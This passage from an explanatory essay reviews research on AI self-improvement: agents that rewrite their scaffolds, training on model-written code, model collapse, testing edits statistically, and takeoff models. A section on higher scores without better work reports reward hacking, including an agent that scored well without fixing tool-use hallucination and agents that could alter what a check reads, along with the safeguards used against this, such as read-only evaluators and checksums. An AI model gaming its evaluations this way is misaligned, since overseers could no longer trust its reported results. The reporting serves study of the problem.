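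Removing either kind of additional evidence lowered the Mendel system's score on Polyglot. It scored 79.7 percent without comparisons between two problems and 74.6 percent without comparisons between branches. The second score is below the Huxley system's, even though the Huxley system uses neither kind of comparison, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence that one method is better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs, and that other runs or problems might give different results.

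### Other models and other tasks

Improvements can carry over from one generation of models to the next if a scaffold written by one model also helps its successors. Zhang and colleagues tested other models in the scaffold produced by their SWE-bench search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, solved 19.0 percent of the problems with the starting scaffold and 59.5 percent with the improved one. With o3-mini, the share rose from 23.0 to 33.0 percent.

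The Polyglot scaffold transferred much less well. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the full benchmark from 32.0 to 33.3 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6 to 36.8. Many of its edits may have compensated for weaknesses particular to o3-mini, the model that solved the exercises during the search. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting scaffold raised the score from 14.2 to 32.0 percent, slightly more than the search achieved with 80 rounds of edits.

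Liu and colleagues found larger gains from transfer with newer models. The scaffold that the Mendel system developed on SWE-bench with the Qwen model raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 45.0 to 75.0 percent. With the starting scaffold, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had scored well below the small Qwen model's 68.3 percent. Part of the gain may therefore have come from fixing a poor match between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and that scaffold.

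Transfer between benchmarks was also mixed. The Darwin agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, close to the 30.7 percent scored by the agent developed on Polyglot. The Darwin agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent. The Mendel agent developed on Polyglot did better, raising the score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, from 16.7 to 26.7 percent, while the Huxley agent's score there fell to 13.3 percent.

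These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely adapted to particular test problems. But the new tasks were programming tasks with automatic tests, much like those used for selection, and SWE-bench has flaws. The results don't show that the agents became better at choosing experiments or training models.

### Scaffolds designed by people

When Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper, OpenHands, a scaffold designed by people, was the best open-source system on SWE-bench Verified among those whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced. On the same 200 problems and with the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, OpenHands solved 51.0 percent and the Darwin agent solved 50.0 percent. The Darwin search started from two basic tools and took about two weeks to reach that score. The Darwin agent still scored below the best closed-source systems. On Polyglot, it clearly outperformed Aider, a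 popular coding tool whose developers had tested it against that benchmark for more than a year.

Matching OpenHands is an achievement for a search in which nobody guided the individual edits. But people had already built coding tools with precise editing, repeated attempts and a step for choosing among solutions, and the models may have learned about such designs from their training text. Zelikman and colleagues likewise didn't believe STOP's scaffolds were better than those of human experts. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that agents can automate this kind of engineering than that they can improve on what people have done.

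All of these agents also depend on a model they can't improve. A better scaffold can make fuller use of the model's abilities, but the model still proposes and writes the edits. Premise 5 covers how far such gains can continue. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training script and train a new model, but they left this out of their experiments because of the computing required.

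## Training models on code that models wrote

Training a model on programs it has written changes its weights, so the gain no longer depends on a later run finding the right file. Developers may do this deliberately by having a model write code, filtering it and training on what remains. It also happens unplanned, because people publish code that models wrote and later models train on public repositories. In either case, the result depends mostly on how the code is selected before training.

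### Copying without a filter

A model has nothing to learn from a faithful sample of its own output. Let p(x) be the probability it gives to a program x, and let ∇ stand for the rate of change with respect to each weight. Training moves the weights in whatever direction makes the sampled programs more probable. Averaged over everything the model might write, that direction is zero:

Σₓ p(x) · ∇ log p(x) = ∇ Σₓ p(x) = ∇ 1 = 0

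If the model puts a bug in 30 percent of its functions, so does the average sample, and training aims for 30 percent again.

Real samples are finite, so the weights still change, but at random. If a technique appears in one file in 1,000, and the next model is trained on 1,000 files from the current one, there is a 37 percent chance that none of those files contains the technique. A model that simply matched the observed frequencies would then never write it, and neither would any model trained on its output. Sampling at a low temperature makes this loss more likely, because it suppresses rare choices by design.

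In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model on the output of the one before. They called the resulting degradation model collapse and found that rare content disappeared first. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers normally keep their old data. When the researchers added each generation's output to the original human data, the models did not collapse.

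A counting example shows why this helps. Suppose 1 percent of files use some technique and each generation writes 10,000 files. One round of sampling shifts the measured frequency by about 0.1 percentage points. If each batch replaces the last, the random shifts accumulate, and after 100 rounds they typically add up to about 1 point, as much as the frequency itself. If developers keep every batch, the second one makes up only half of the data, the third a third, and so on. The variance of the total error then stays below

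1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the variance from a single round. The typical error never exceeds 0.13 points, however many rounds there are. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for linear regression.

The two results are compatible, since one concerns replacing human data and the other concerns adding to it. In practice, the risk of decline depends on which of these a training process resembles. Keeping the human data prevents the decline but doesn't improve the model. Chen and colleagues' survey still lists model collapse among the main ways self-improvement loops fail, and links it to weak or missing outside checks.

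### What a filter adds

A round of filtered training goes as follows:

1. The model writes programming problems.
2. It writes many solutions to each problem.
3. An ordinary program runs the solutions and discards those that fail.
4. Training makes the remaining solutions more probable.

If a fraction a of the attempts pass, each passing solution is 1/a times as common in the training data as in the model's own output. Filtering by running the code therefore adds log₂(1/a) bits of information per solution kept, which is 3.3 bits when 10 percent pass and 0.15 bits when 90 percent pass. If every attempt passes, the filter adds nothing and the round is no different from plain copying. The first small step of this training also changes the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

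The formula suggests why gains fade on a fixed set of problems. A model that learned perfectly from the first round would pass every time in the second, leaving no failures to filter out. Further gains require new problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, ran such a process on programming puzzles. A puzzle is a function that checks an answer, and a solution is a function that produces one. Here is a simple example:

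```
def f(s: str):
    return len(s) == 1000 and s.count("ab") == 500

def g():
    return "ab" * 500

assert f(g())
```

The team used GPT-Neo, a family of small open models. They gave each model sample puzzles written by people, and it wrote new ones. The team discarded about half of these as invalid, duplicate or trivial. The model then made 128 attempts at each remaining puzzle, and the team kept up to eight correct solutions per puzzle. The first round produced 25,000 puzzle-solution pairs, and the second produced a million.

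The largest model, with 2.7 billion weights, initially solved 7.5 percent of 228 unseen puzzles within 100 attempts, and 20.6 percent after two rounds. Most of the gain came from the first round, even though the second used 40 times as much data. Haluptzok and colleagues stopped there because further rounds were expensive and performance seemed to have leveled off.

They also measured the filter's contribution by training the same model on a million solutions from Codex, which was much better at programming. Unchecked solutions raised the model's score to 21.5 percent, and checked ones to 38.2 percent. So a model can improve by copying a better one even without a filter. The filter can also make a weaker model's solutions useful. Checked solutions from a model with only 125 million weights raised the larger model's score to 15.4 percent.

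All of these models had already learned from human code. *Towards Self-Improving Language Models for Code Generation*, a 2024 workshop paper, describes small models that started from random weights and used no human-written code. Each model guided a search for programs that solved given problems, then trained on the solutions. As the model improved, the search became more efficient and could solve harder problems. This shows that a model can learn to program without human code, although these small models are far from being useful coding agents.

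### Models that set their own problems

A model that writes its own exercises could keep writing easy ones. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by rewarding the model for proposing problems that are hard but that it can sometimes solve. If s is the share of the model's attempts that solve a problem, the reward for proposing it is 1 − s, or 0 if every attempt fails. The reward for a problem that the model solves one time in ten is therefore 0.9.

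Each exercise involves a program, an input and an output. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python supplies the correct answers by running the code. The process started from one program, which returned its input unchanged.

Training was continuous, so there were no separate rounds to compare. The table gives average scores on programming and mathematics benchmarks before and after training for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open code model. The overall score is the average of the programming and mathematics scores.

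| Weights | Programming | Mathematics | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
| 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |

The models practiced only on code, yet most of the gain was in mathematics. On tests resembling the exercises, the smallest model leveled off after about 200 training steps, while the two larger ones kept improving. The "zero" in the title refers only to the exercises, since the models had already learned from large amounts of human text. What they had learned probably matters a lot, because Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, gained only 3.2 points from the same method.

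In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) objected to *Absolute Zero* on the grounds that a person who practiced with only a Python interpreter could master Python but would miss most of what real software contains. They built a system that practices on real projects instead. A model first breaks a project by deleting code or undoing an old change, and weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. The same model then tries to repair the broken version, using what those tests originally required.

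Wei and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight model in this way. It gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-bench Pro, and it outperformed a version that learned from bug reports and tests prepared by people throughout training. They describe the improvement as steady, so the experiment doesn't show where the gains would end.

When told only to introduce a bug, the model tended to change a single line, which taught it little about repairs. It learned more from bugs made by deleting larger pieces of code, and most from a mix of deletions and reversals of old changes. Rewarding bugs of the right difficulty made almost no difference, perhaps because a success rate based on a few attempts is too noisy to learn from. Training only on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier runs gave smaller gains than continuing to make new ones.

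This system needs less human preparation than ordinary training on software tasks, but it still relies on human work. The projects came with working code and tests, so the model always had a correct version to break and a way to check the repair.

### Where the gains stop

Several groups have found that models trained in such loops improve quickly and then stall. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) experimented on a self-play coding task and traced the stall to rounds that produced more data but did not give the model more to learn. They recommend bringing in outside material and giving the model more weights and more computation per problem as the exercises get harder.

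New exercises can also differ in wording but practice the same skill, such as a problem about sorting train timetables and another about sorting exam results. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies this as one reason self-play fails to keep improving the model. Another is that a system may check for variety only within the current batch and so return to the same kinds of problem in later rounds.

According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), once a model has learned what it can from the data, further training behaves like self-distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce its own output. At that point the model is copying again, and some studies report that scores fall if the loop continues.

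The methods described so far all rely on running code to check it. In *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (October 2026), Lee, Xu and colleagues tried a loop in which the model also judges its own work. They used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. In each cycle, the model tries different ways of dividing a task among copies of itself and keeps the one it judges best. It then carries out each task 18 times using that division, ranks the results, and trains on records of the best 15 or so.

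They ran two cycles and tested the model on public benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Original | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench, scientific programming | 28.8% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
| MLR-Bench, machine-learning research, score out of 10 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| MLR-Bench, papers finished out of 60 | 31 | 36 | 50 |
| MLR-Bench, average score of finished papers | 3.07 | 3.00 | 2.88 |
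| SWE-bench Verified | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line tasks | 37.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |

On the research benchmark, the gain grew from the first cycle to the second, which is unusual. It came from the model finishing more papers, since an unfinished paper scores zero. The finished papers didn't score any higher. On the two benchmarks closest to ordinary software work, scores fell slightly, by about as much as they vary between runs.

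Other models also judged the results on three research tasks held out of training. The first-cycle model's work beat the original's in 53.9 percent of verdicts, and the second-cycle model's beat the original's in 69.9 percent. Part of the improvement, however, came from a habit of delegating work, which the original model could already do. Across 11 tasks, the first-cycle model won 62.4 percent of verdicts when neither model received advice on how to work, but only 53.5 percent when both were told to organize a team.

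The best sign of recursion is that the first-cycle model proposed better ways to divide the work than the original model did. When the original model carried out both sets of proposals, the first-cycle model's won 64 percent of the time. This is a gain in one part of the self-improvement process, but two cycles are too few to tell whether it would last.

### Machine-written code in public repositories

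In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) estimated that by December 2024, models had written about 30.1 percent of the Python functions that contributors in the United States added or substantially changed in public code on GitHub. The share was 24.3 percent in Germany, 21.6 percent in India and 11.7 percent in China.

To get these figures, they trained a classifier on human-written functions, mostly from 2018, and machine-written versions of them. One language model described each human-written function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. Given one function of each kind, the classifier picks out the machine-written one 96.4 percent of the time.

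That figure doesn't give the error in the 30 percent estimate. For instance, if a classifier caught 90 percent of machine-written functions and wrongly flagged 10 percent of human ones, a raw count of 30 percent would mean a true share of 25 percent. The estimated share for 2020 is close to zero, which suggests that the classifier wrongly flags little of the older human code. But human style may have changed since then, partly because programmers pick up habits from the models they use. The estimate also covers only open-source Python.

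Searching for labels gives much less complete results. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) searched GitHub in February 2024 and found 82,413 files whose comments credited an AI tool, but most people who use such tools probably leave no comment. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) has the same limitation because it also relies on comments. The estimate from Daniotti and colleagues is more informative, but it predates much of the spread of coding agents, so the share of new code written by AI is probably higher now. AI's share of all public code is lower than its share of new code, because so much public code is older.

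This changes what the next model learns to predict. If m is the share of the training code that an older model wrote, the ideal prediction for a new file is

p(new) = (1 − m) · p(human) + m · p(old model)

The training mixture now includes code written by the older model. If people published that code unchanged and at random, fresh human code would keep shrinking the model's errors from one generation to the next. At m = 0.3, a choice that the old model makes 10 percentage points too often would be 3 points too common in the next model and 0.9 points too common in the one after.

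Actual models pass on errors less neutrally, because low-temperature sampling and post-training make their choices more consistent. Majority voting therefore works less well when a single model wrote much of the code. For example, 60 percent of programmers might get a line right, with the rest split evenly among eight different mistakes, while an older model always makes the same one of those eight. If the older model wrote 30 percent of the code, the right version would still be the most common, at 42 percent against 33.5 percent for the model's mistake. But if its share rose above about 35 percent, its mistake would become the most common version, and a new model sampled at a low temperature would usually repeat it.

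But programmers usually run a model's code, fix some of the mistakes and throw away what doesn't work before they publish it. Machine-written code in a repository may therefore be better than the model's typical output, like the checked solutions that improved GPT-Neo. A model trained on this code learns to predict the combined work of earlier models and the people who corrected them. Premise 3 could also come true this way without anyone planning it, and across companies, since code written with one company's model can end up in the training data for another's.

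## Telling an improvement from a mere change

A next-token predictor ranks edits by how likely a programmer is to write them, not by how much they help. For example, a training script looks equally normal whether an engineer halves the learning rate or doubles it. Programmers often don't know which edit is better until they try both. Under Premise 4, some available check can determine which is better.

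### Demanding a proof

The strictest check is a mathematical proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that starts with a problem solver and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms about its hardware, its own initial code and its environment, along with a utility function, a formula for how well it can expect to do over its remaining lifetime. The proof searcher works as follows:

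1. It generates a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof.
2. It checks whether the proof shows that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is.
3. If so, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.
4. If not, the search continues.

If the machine leaves its program unchanged, it can keep searching and may find a better rewrite later. A valid proof therefore shows that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for any alternative the search might find. If the axioms are true, the machine never accepts a change that only looks useful.

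Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful, misses some useful changes. Any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine can't make improvements that it can't prove useful, or whose proofs take too long to find. A literal reading of Rice's theorem might rule out proofs of all but trivial improvements. Schmidhuber replied that the theorem concerns infinite classes of cases, while a real machine handles a limited number of events in its lifetime. Some proofs could be easy, such as one showing that it is worthwhile to double the speed of a routine the machine will use for years.

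For a learned system, the main difficulty is finding axioms that predict an edit's effects. If an edit gives a coding agent a new search tool, the benefit depends on how a network with billions of weights responds to the tool's description, and on which bugs people bring to the agent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues describe a testing tool that suits one setup but confuses the agent in another. For most changes, they consider it impossible in practice to prove a benefit. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) add in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that formal reasoning can handle probabilities but lacks an accurate enough model of the learning system.

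An engineer can sometimes prove a narrower claim, such as that a new kernel computes the same function as the old one. For most other edits, the engineer has to try them and measure the result.

### When good edits are rare

Measurements are sometimes wrong, and the errors matter most when few edits are improvements. Suppose one edit in 1,000 improves the code, and a test passes 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. The table shows what happens to 100,000 proposed edits.

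| | Good edits | Bad edits | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Pass one test | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Pass a second, independent test | 81 | 10 | 89% |

The test is right about 99 percent of the time, but 92 percent of the edits it accepts are bad. Each independent test an edit passes multiplies the odds that it is good by 90, the ratio of the pass rate for good edits to the pass rate for bad ones. The odds start at 1 to 999, so passing one test isn't enough to make an edit more likely to be good than bad.

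A better proposer also helps. If one edit in ten is good, a single test leaves 91 percent good edits among those accepted.

In *Will GPT-5 be able to self-improve?*, a LessWrong post from before GPT-5 existed, the writer guessed that about 0.1 percent of a model's suggestions for improving language models would succeed. The writer thought this would be enough if an automated process could generate and test millions of suggestions. A commenter replied that at such a rate, most apparent improvements would be false positives if the evaluations were even slightly imperfect.

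### Why a second test helps less than it should

The share of good edits among those accepted rises from 8 to 89 percent only if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. Suppose one in ten of the bad edits that passed the first test did so because of a flaw in both tests, such as neither trying an empty list. About 100 of the 999 bad edits then pass the second test too, and the share of good edits is 43 percent. Shared flaws are common because the same people often write both tests or take them from the same benchmark.

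Reusing a test causes a similar problem. An agent that sees which edits scored well will propose more like them, including edits that help only on the tasks in that test. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) studied this with agents that rewrite their scaffolds, in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*. They used two models on three benchmarks, one of them in programming, and ran each combination five times for 30 rounds. When the system kept any edit that scored higher on its validation tasks, an average of 45.59 percent of the accepted edits were not improvements.

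Gao and colleagues then required stronger evidence before accepting an edit, and raised the requirement for tasks that earlier rounds had used. This cut the share of non-improvements to 2.78 percent. The guarantee they proved is much looser. Under their settings, on average no more than 30 percent of accepted edits will lower the true score by 10 percentage points or more. The guarantee holds only if the bias from reusing tasks stays below a chosen limit, and they give no way to work out that limit from data.

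The final scores differed much less than the error rates. On average across the six combinations, the simple rule gained 23.6 points and the stricter one 24.8. The simple rule accepted about half of the real improvements, while the stricter one accepted about 14 percent. Accepting bad edits did limited damage here because later good edits made up for it. If only one edit in 1,000 were good, the simple rule would probably do much worse.

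A test can also be too strict to be useful. Wu and colleagues' method limits the chance of accepting even one useless edit over the whole process. When Gao and colleagues tried two versions of it, one accepted no edits and the other accepted three across all the runs.

Wu and colleagues explain why certainty costs so much. Let μ be the true gain, α the chance of accepting a useless edit and β the chance of rejecting the good one. For one standard test, it is enough to compare the old and new versions on n fresh tasks, where

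n > (2 / μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

With a 5 percent false positive rate and a 10 percent chance of missing a real gain, detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes about 8,400 tasks, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 211,000. SWE-bench Verified has only 500. More efficient statistical tests may need far fewer tasks, but the number still rises steeply as gains shrink.

Repeated attempts make this harder because each one adds a risk of error. To keep the total risk below δ, Wu and colleagues suggest allowing the k-th attempt a risk of δ / [k(k + 1)], so the tenth attempt is allowed less than 1 percent of the total risk. A self-improving system therefore needs more evidence per edit the longer it runs, unless it accepts a growing risk of error.

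Some systems discard edits when the evidence for them is weak. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes agents that spend a night diagnosing their own failures and testing edits. On most nights they kept nothing. On the night that produced a lasting edit, five tests clearly favored it and none went against it. Some of the tests used tasks that had played no part in developing the edit. That night took 15 rounds of work, fewer than any night that ended without an edit.

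### When judging is easier than producing

A model can also serve as its own verifier. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much this can help. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers from a model f. If a verifier g filters those answers, the generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f, after filtering by g) − J(f)

Suppose a model answers 40 percent of questions correctly, and its filter keeps 90 percent of the correct answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the filter keeps 36 correct and 18 wrong ones, so 67 percent of the kept answers are correct, a gap of 27 points over the original 40 percent. Training on the kept answers can move the model toward 67 percent. If the filter kept correct and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero and the model would gain nothing from the filter.

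Song and colleagues used base models so that post-training wouldn't confound the comparison. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged its own answers. On mathematics problems, the smallest models mostly had no positive gap. With some ways of asking the models to judge, the gap grew with training compute, after adjusting for how much room each model had to improve.

On trivia questions, the gap was below 1 point even for a model with 72 billion weights that answered 41 percent correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact can't recognize it either. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 8.8 percent to 25.8 percent, while smaller models in the family gained almost nothing. Checking a sudoku is easier than solving one, but filtering only helps if the model can do the checking.

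When Song and colleagues repeated the process on mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for both large and small models. By then, the filter probably couldn't detect most of the remaining mistakes. The models' answers also became less varied. The models solved more problems when given a few attempts but fewer when given many, perhaps because the filter rejected unusual correct answers.

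The judging methods overlapped only partly, so combining them helped. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the best single method gave a gap of 5.3 points, and requiring two methods to agree raised it to 7.7. The same model made both judgments, so their agreement is still a much weaker check than a second test from an independent source.

Running a program usually makes judging it easier still, compared with writing it, because much of the checking is automatic. This gives code an advantage over trivia and is consistent with the gains from training on checked solutions. But when testing an edit requires a training run, judging the edit takes far more time and compute than writing it.

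### Higher scores without better work

A process that selects for a score also selects for any way of raising the score without doing the task. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they applied the Darwin Gödel Machine to tool-use hallucination, in which a model claims to have used a tool that it never ran. One agent scored high without fixing the fault. An agent that can rewrite its own code can also change the output that a check uses, so the check may stop detecting a fault that is still there.

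*SpecBench* (2026) tests for a similar problem in software. Agents receive a description of a program and visible tests that exercise its features one at a time. Hidden tests then use those features together, as a real user would. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the code.

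*SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking, meaning that an agent scores well without doing the task. Some of the gap may be ordinary failure, since an agent could build each feature honestly and still connect them incorrectly. The difference matters less for Premise 4, because in both cases the program passes the visible tests but doesn't work. The trend with size is also a bad sign for self-improvement, where the software may be a large training system.

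Developers can at least stop an agent from changing the evaluator. *TDAD* (2026) describes a small loop in which Claude improves a testing tool for coding agents. The developers made the evaluation script read-only and used a checksum, a short code computed from the file, to detect tampering. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), an evaluator outside the agents measures every change to the training code. These precautions don't help if the score measures the wrong thing.

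That happened in *MLE Agents* (2026), where agents improved models that rank results in a large recommendation system. The first version kept 10 of 64 changes to one model and 5 of 43 to another, based on how well each changed model predicted clicks in stored data. This score gave too much weight to easy cases in which users were plainly heading for a particular page. Changes that improved the score did not reliably improve results in live use, although nothing in the paper suggests that the agents were exploiting the score.

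### What a test costs

A unit test takes seconds, but testing a change to how a leading model is trained takes a full training run. In *MLE Agents*, feedback on the recommendation models took hours, and even that delay became the main limit on how many ideas the agents could try.

The usual remedy is to run quick tests first. The loop in *TDAD* discards any edit that fails the unit tests and tries the rest on 5 to 25 SWE-bench problems. It accepted 4 of 15 edits. The best one cut a set of instructions from 107 lines to 20, and the share of problems solved rose from 12 to 50 percent. A sample of 25 problems can reveal a gain that large, but when about half the problems are solved, the standard error is 10 points, so the sample would often miss a gain of 3 points or show one that isn't real.

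The LessWrong post proposed the same approach for training methods, testing edits on toy models first, then on medium and large ones. Suppose a small run takes 1 unit of compute, a medium run 100 and a large run 10,000, and each has the pass rates from the earlier example. Out of a million edits, about 10,900 reach the medium runs and 910 reach the large ones. This takes around 11 million units in total, whereas testing every edit in a large run would take 10 billion.

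This saving of about 900 times depends on small runs predicting the results of large ones. Some edits may help only in short runs, while others may help only at large scale and be discarded in the first stage. The LessWrong writer accepted that self-improvement would probably not take off if gains were so subtle that only a multimillion-dollar run could reveal them, but expected the process to find strong improvements that would be obvious in a network with 100,000 weights and persist at each larger size. In Karpathy's autoresearch, modest gains did persist, but only from one tiny network to another.

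### Scoring edits before they run

If a system could predict which edits will work, it could save its tests for those. An October 2026 paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, tried this on agents that rewrite their scaffolds. Its starting point is a theorem about the random draw that the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses to choose parents. If an agent and its descendants have solved s problems and failed f, the average value of the draw is

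(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

For a new edit with no results, this is 1/2, and the theorem shows that the whole distribution is the same whatever the edit contains. A careful bug fix and an edit that deletes the main loop would look equally promising. The result follows directly from the formula for the draw, but it shows that the method doesn't use the contents of the edit.

The paper's alternative scores each edit with a formula that uses the parent's success rate and eight numbers derived from the edit's text. Each run first tests 96 edits to set the formula's coefficients. It then goes through 24 rounds, generating eight edits in each and testing only the highest-scoring one. The table gives the average share of unseen problems solved over twelve runs per setting. HumanEval+ is a version of HumanEval with more tests.

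| Model and benchmark | Starting scaffold | Huxley method | Scoring by parent only | Scoring the edit too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 85.1% | 84.2% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 86.5% | 85.3% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 25.7% | 23.0% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 64.0% | 60.4% | 65.2% |

Scoring the edit gave the highest average every time, but its advantage over the Huxley method was small. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the advantage was 1.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.9 to 4.7, so it could be due to chance. In the same setting, scoring the edit had a clearer advantage over scoring by parent alone, at 2.8 points with an interval from 0.7 to 5.0. The text of an edit therefore seems to carry some information about its value.

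At least in this form, the formula's predicted scores were only weakly related to the measured scores, with a rank correlation of 0.18 to 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. All methods had the same total number of evaluations, and learning the formula used about two-thirds of them or more to test the 96 initial edits. A formula that worked for many later searches would need those tests only once, but each run in the experiment had to learn its own.

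Better predictions would be more useful where each test requires a training run. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) had an agent judge changes to machine-learning code before running them. Early in the process, the agent was right in 82.8 percent of the cases where it reached a firm verdict. After many successful changes, this fell to 56.9 percent, though it still reached firm verdicts just as often. By then, the obvious improvements had probably been made, and the effects of the remaining changes were harder to predict.

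Showing the agent similar past attempts and their outcomes raised its late accuracy to 83.5 percent. Across three loops totaling 4,000 training runs, choosing edits this way led to better final results for the same number of runs. The agent's judgment still depended on earlier experiments, but it could get more use out of each one.

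## Whether each improvement speeds up the next

When AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to train Gemini, Gemini helped improve the process that produces its successors. That is a feedback loop, but it doesn't show that each gain contributes enough to the next to keep the loop going, as Premise 5 requires. In a July note published by METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham blame much of the confusion about recursive self-improvement on clashing definitions. Some writers use the term for any case where models' abilities help produce better models, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for a process that no longer needs people.

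The simplest model has a single number, k. Each gain brings a further gain k times as large, so a first gain of 10 percent adds up, when k is below 1, to

10 + 10k + 10k² + 10k³ + … = 10 / (1 − k)

If k is 0.5, as in the earlier example of shrinking gains, the total is 20 percent, and if k is 0.9, it is 100 percent. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) develops a fuller model around a similar number, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Such a number can be hard to estimate from the speed of progress. If k is 1.05, the gain per round takes about 14 rounds to double, so the process could be self-amplifying long before anyone noticed. Progress can also be fast when k is well below 1, for example if a company keeps buying more chips.

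### The part that doesn't speed up

Amdahl's law, which Branwen applied to ordinary programming, also limits the gains in AI research. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the speed-up of the whole is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose writing code is 40 percent of AI research work. Making coding 10 times faster would then make the research 1.56 times faster overall. Making coding 100 times faster would raise that to 1.66, and no improvement in coding could raise it past 1.67. The second tenfold improvement therefore adds only 6 percent, so k falls as coding gets faster.

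Amdahl's law assumes that p, the share of the work that is sped up, stays the same, but a more capable system may take over more kinds of work. If 90 percent of the work went 10 times faster, the whole would go 5.3 times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by letting the share of tasks that only people can do shrink as the technology improves. If that share halves whenever the level of technology doubles, the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law doubles too. The model covers only the human bottleneck and leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments.

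Within the training software, the same law limited the benefit of Gemini's faster kernel. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some parts also have little room to improve. For example, a kernel that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. They expect both kinds of limit to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

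*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues for watching the AI company rather than the model. As of 2025, a model's skill at AI research did not translate directly into better future models, because too many other things affected how good those models were. But a company can find what is holding it back, record how its researchers deal with it, and train models to do that work.

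### Returns to research

Research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether AI systems that fully automate AI research would improve fast enough to make up for this, even without more chips. Their model of research returns depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

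Each doubling of software quality requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so the effort that each doubling takes grows by the same factor. If AI does the research and its speed rises in proportion to software quality, the work also goes twice as fast after each doubling. The time for each doubling, relative to the one before, is then

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. With r at 0.7, each takes 1.35 times as long, and the tenth takes about 14 times as long as the first. Software keeps improving when r is below 1, but more and more slowly, whereas in the simple model improvement stops when k is below 1. The feedback still helps a lot when r is 0.7, because at a constant research speed each doubling would take 2.7 times as long as the last.

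If each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine times the length of the first. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so the model has to break down somewhere. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden guess that there is about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in under one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years of progress happening in that time. They allow for the distance to the limits of software and for many researchers working in parallel getting in each other's way. That interference matters a good deal, because if twice the software quality made research only 1.6 times as fast, each doubling would take 1.11 times as long as the last, even with r at 1.2.

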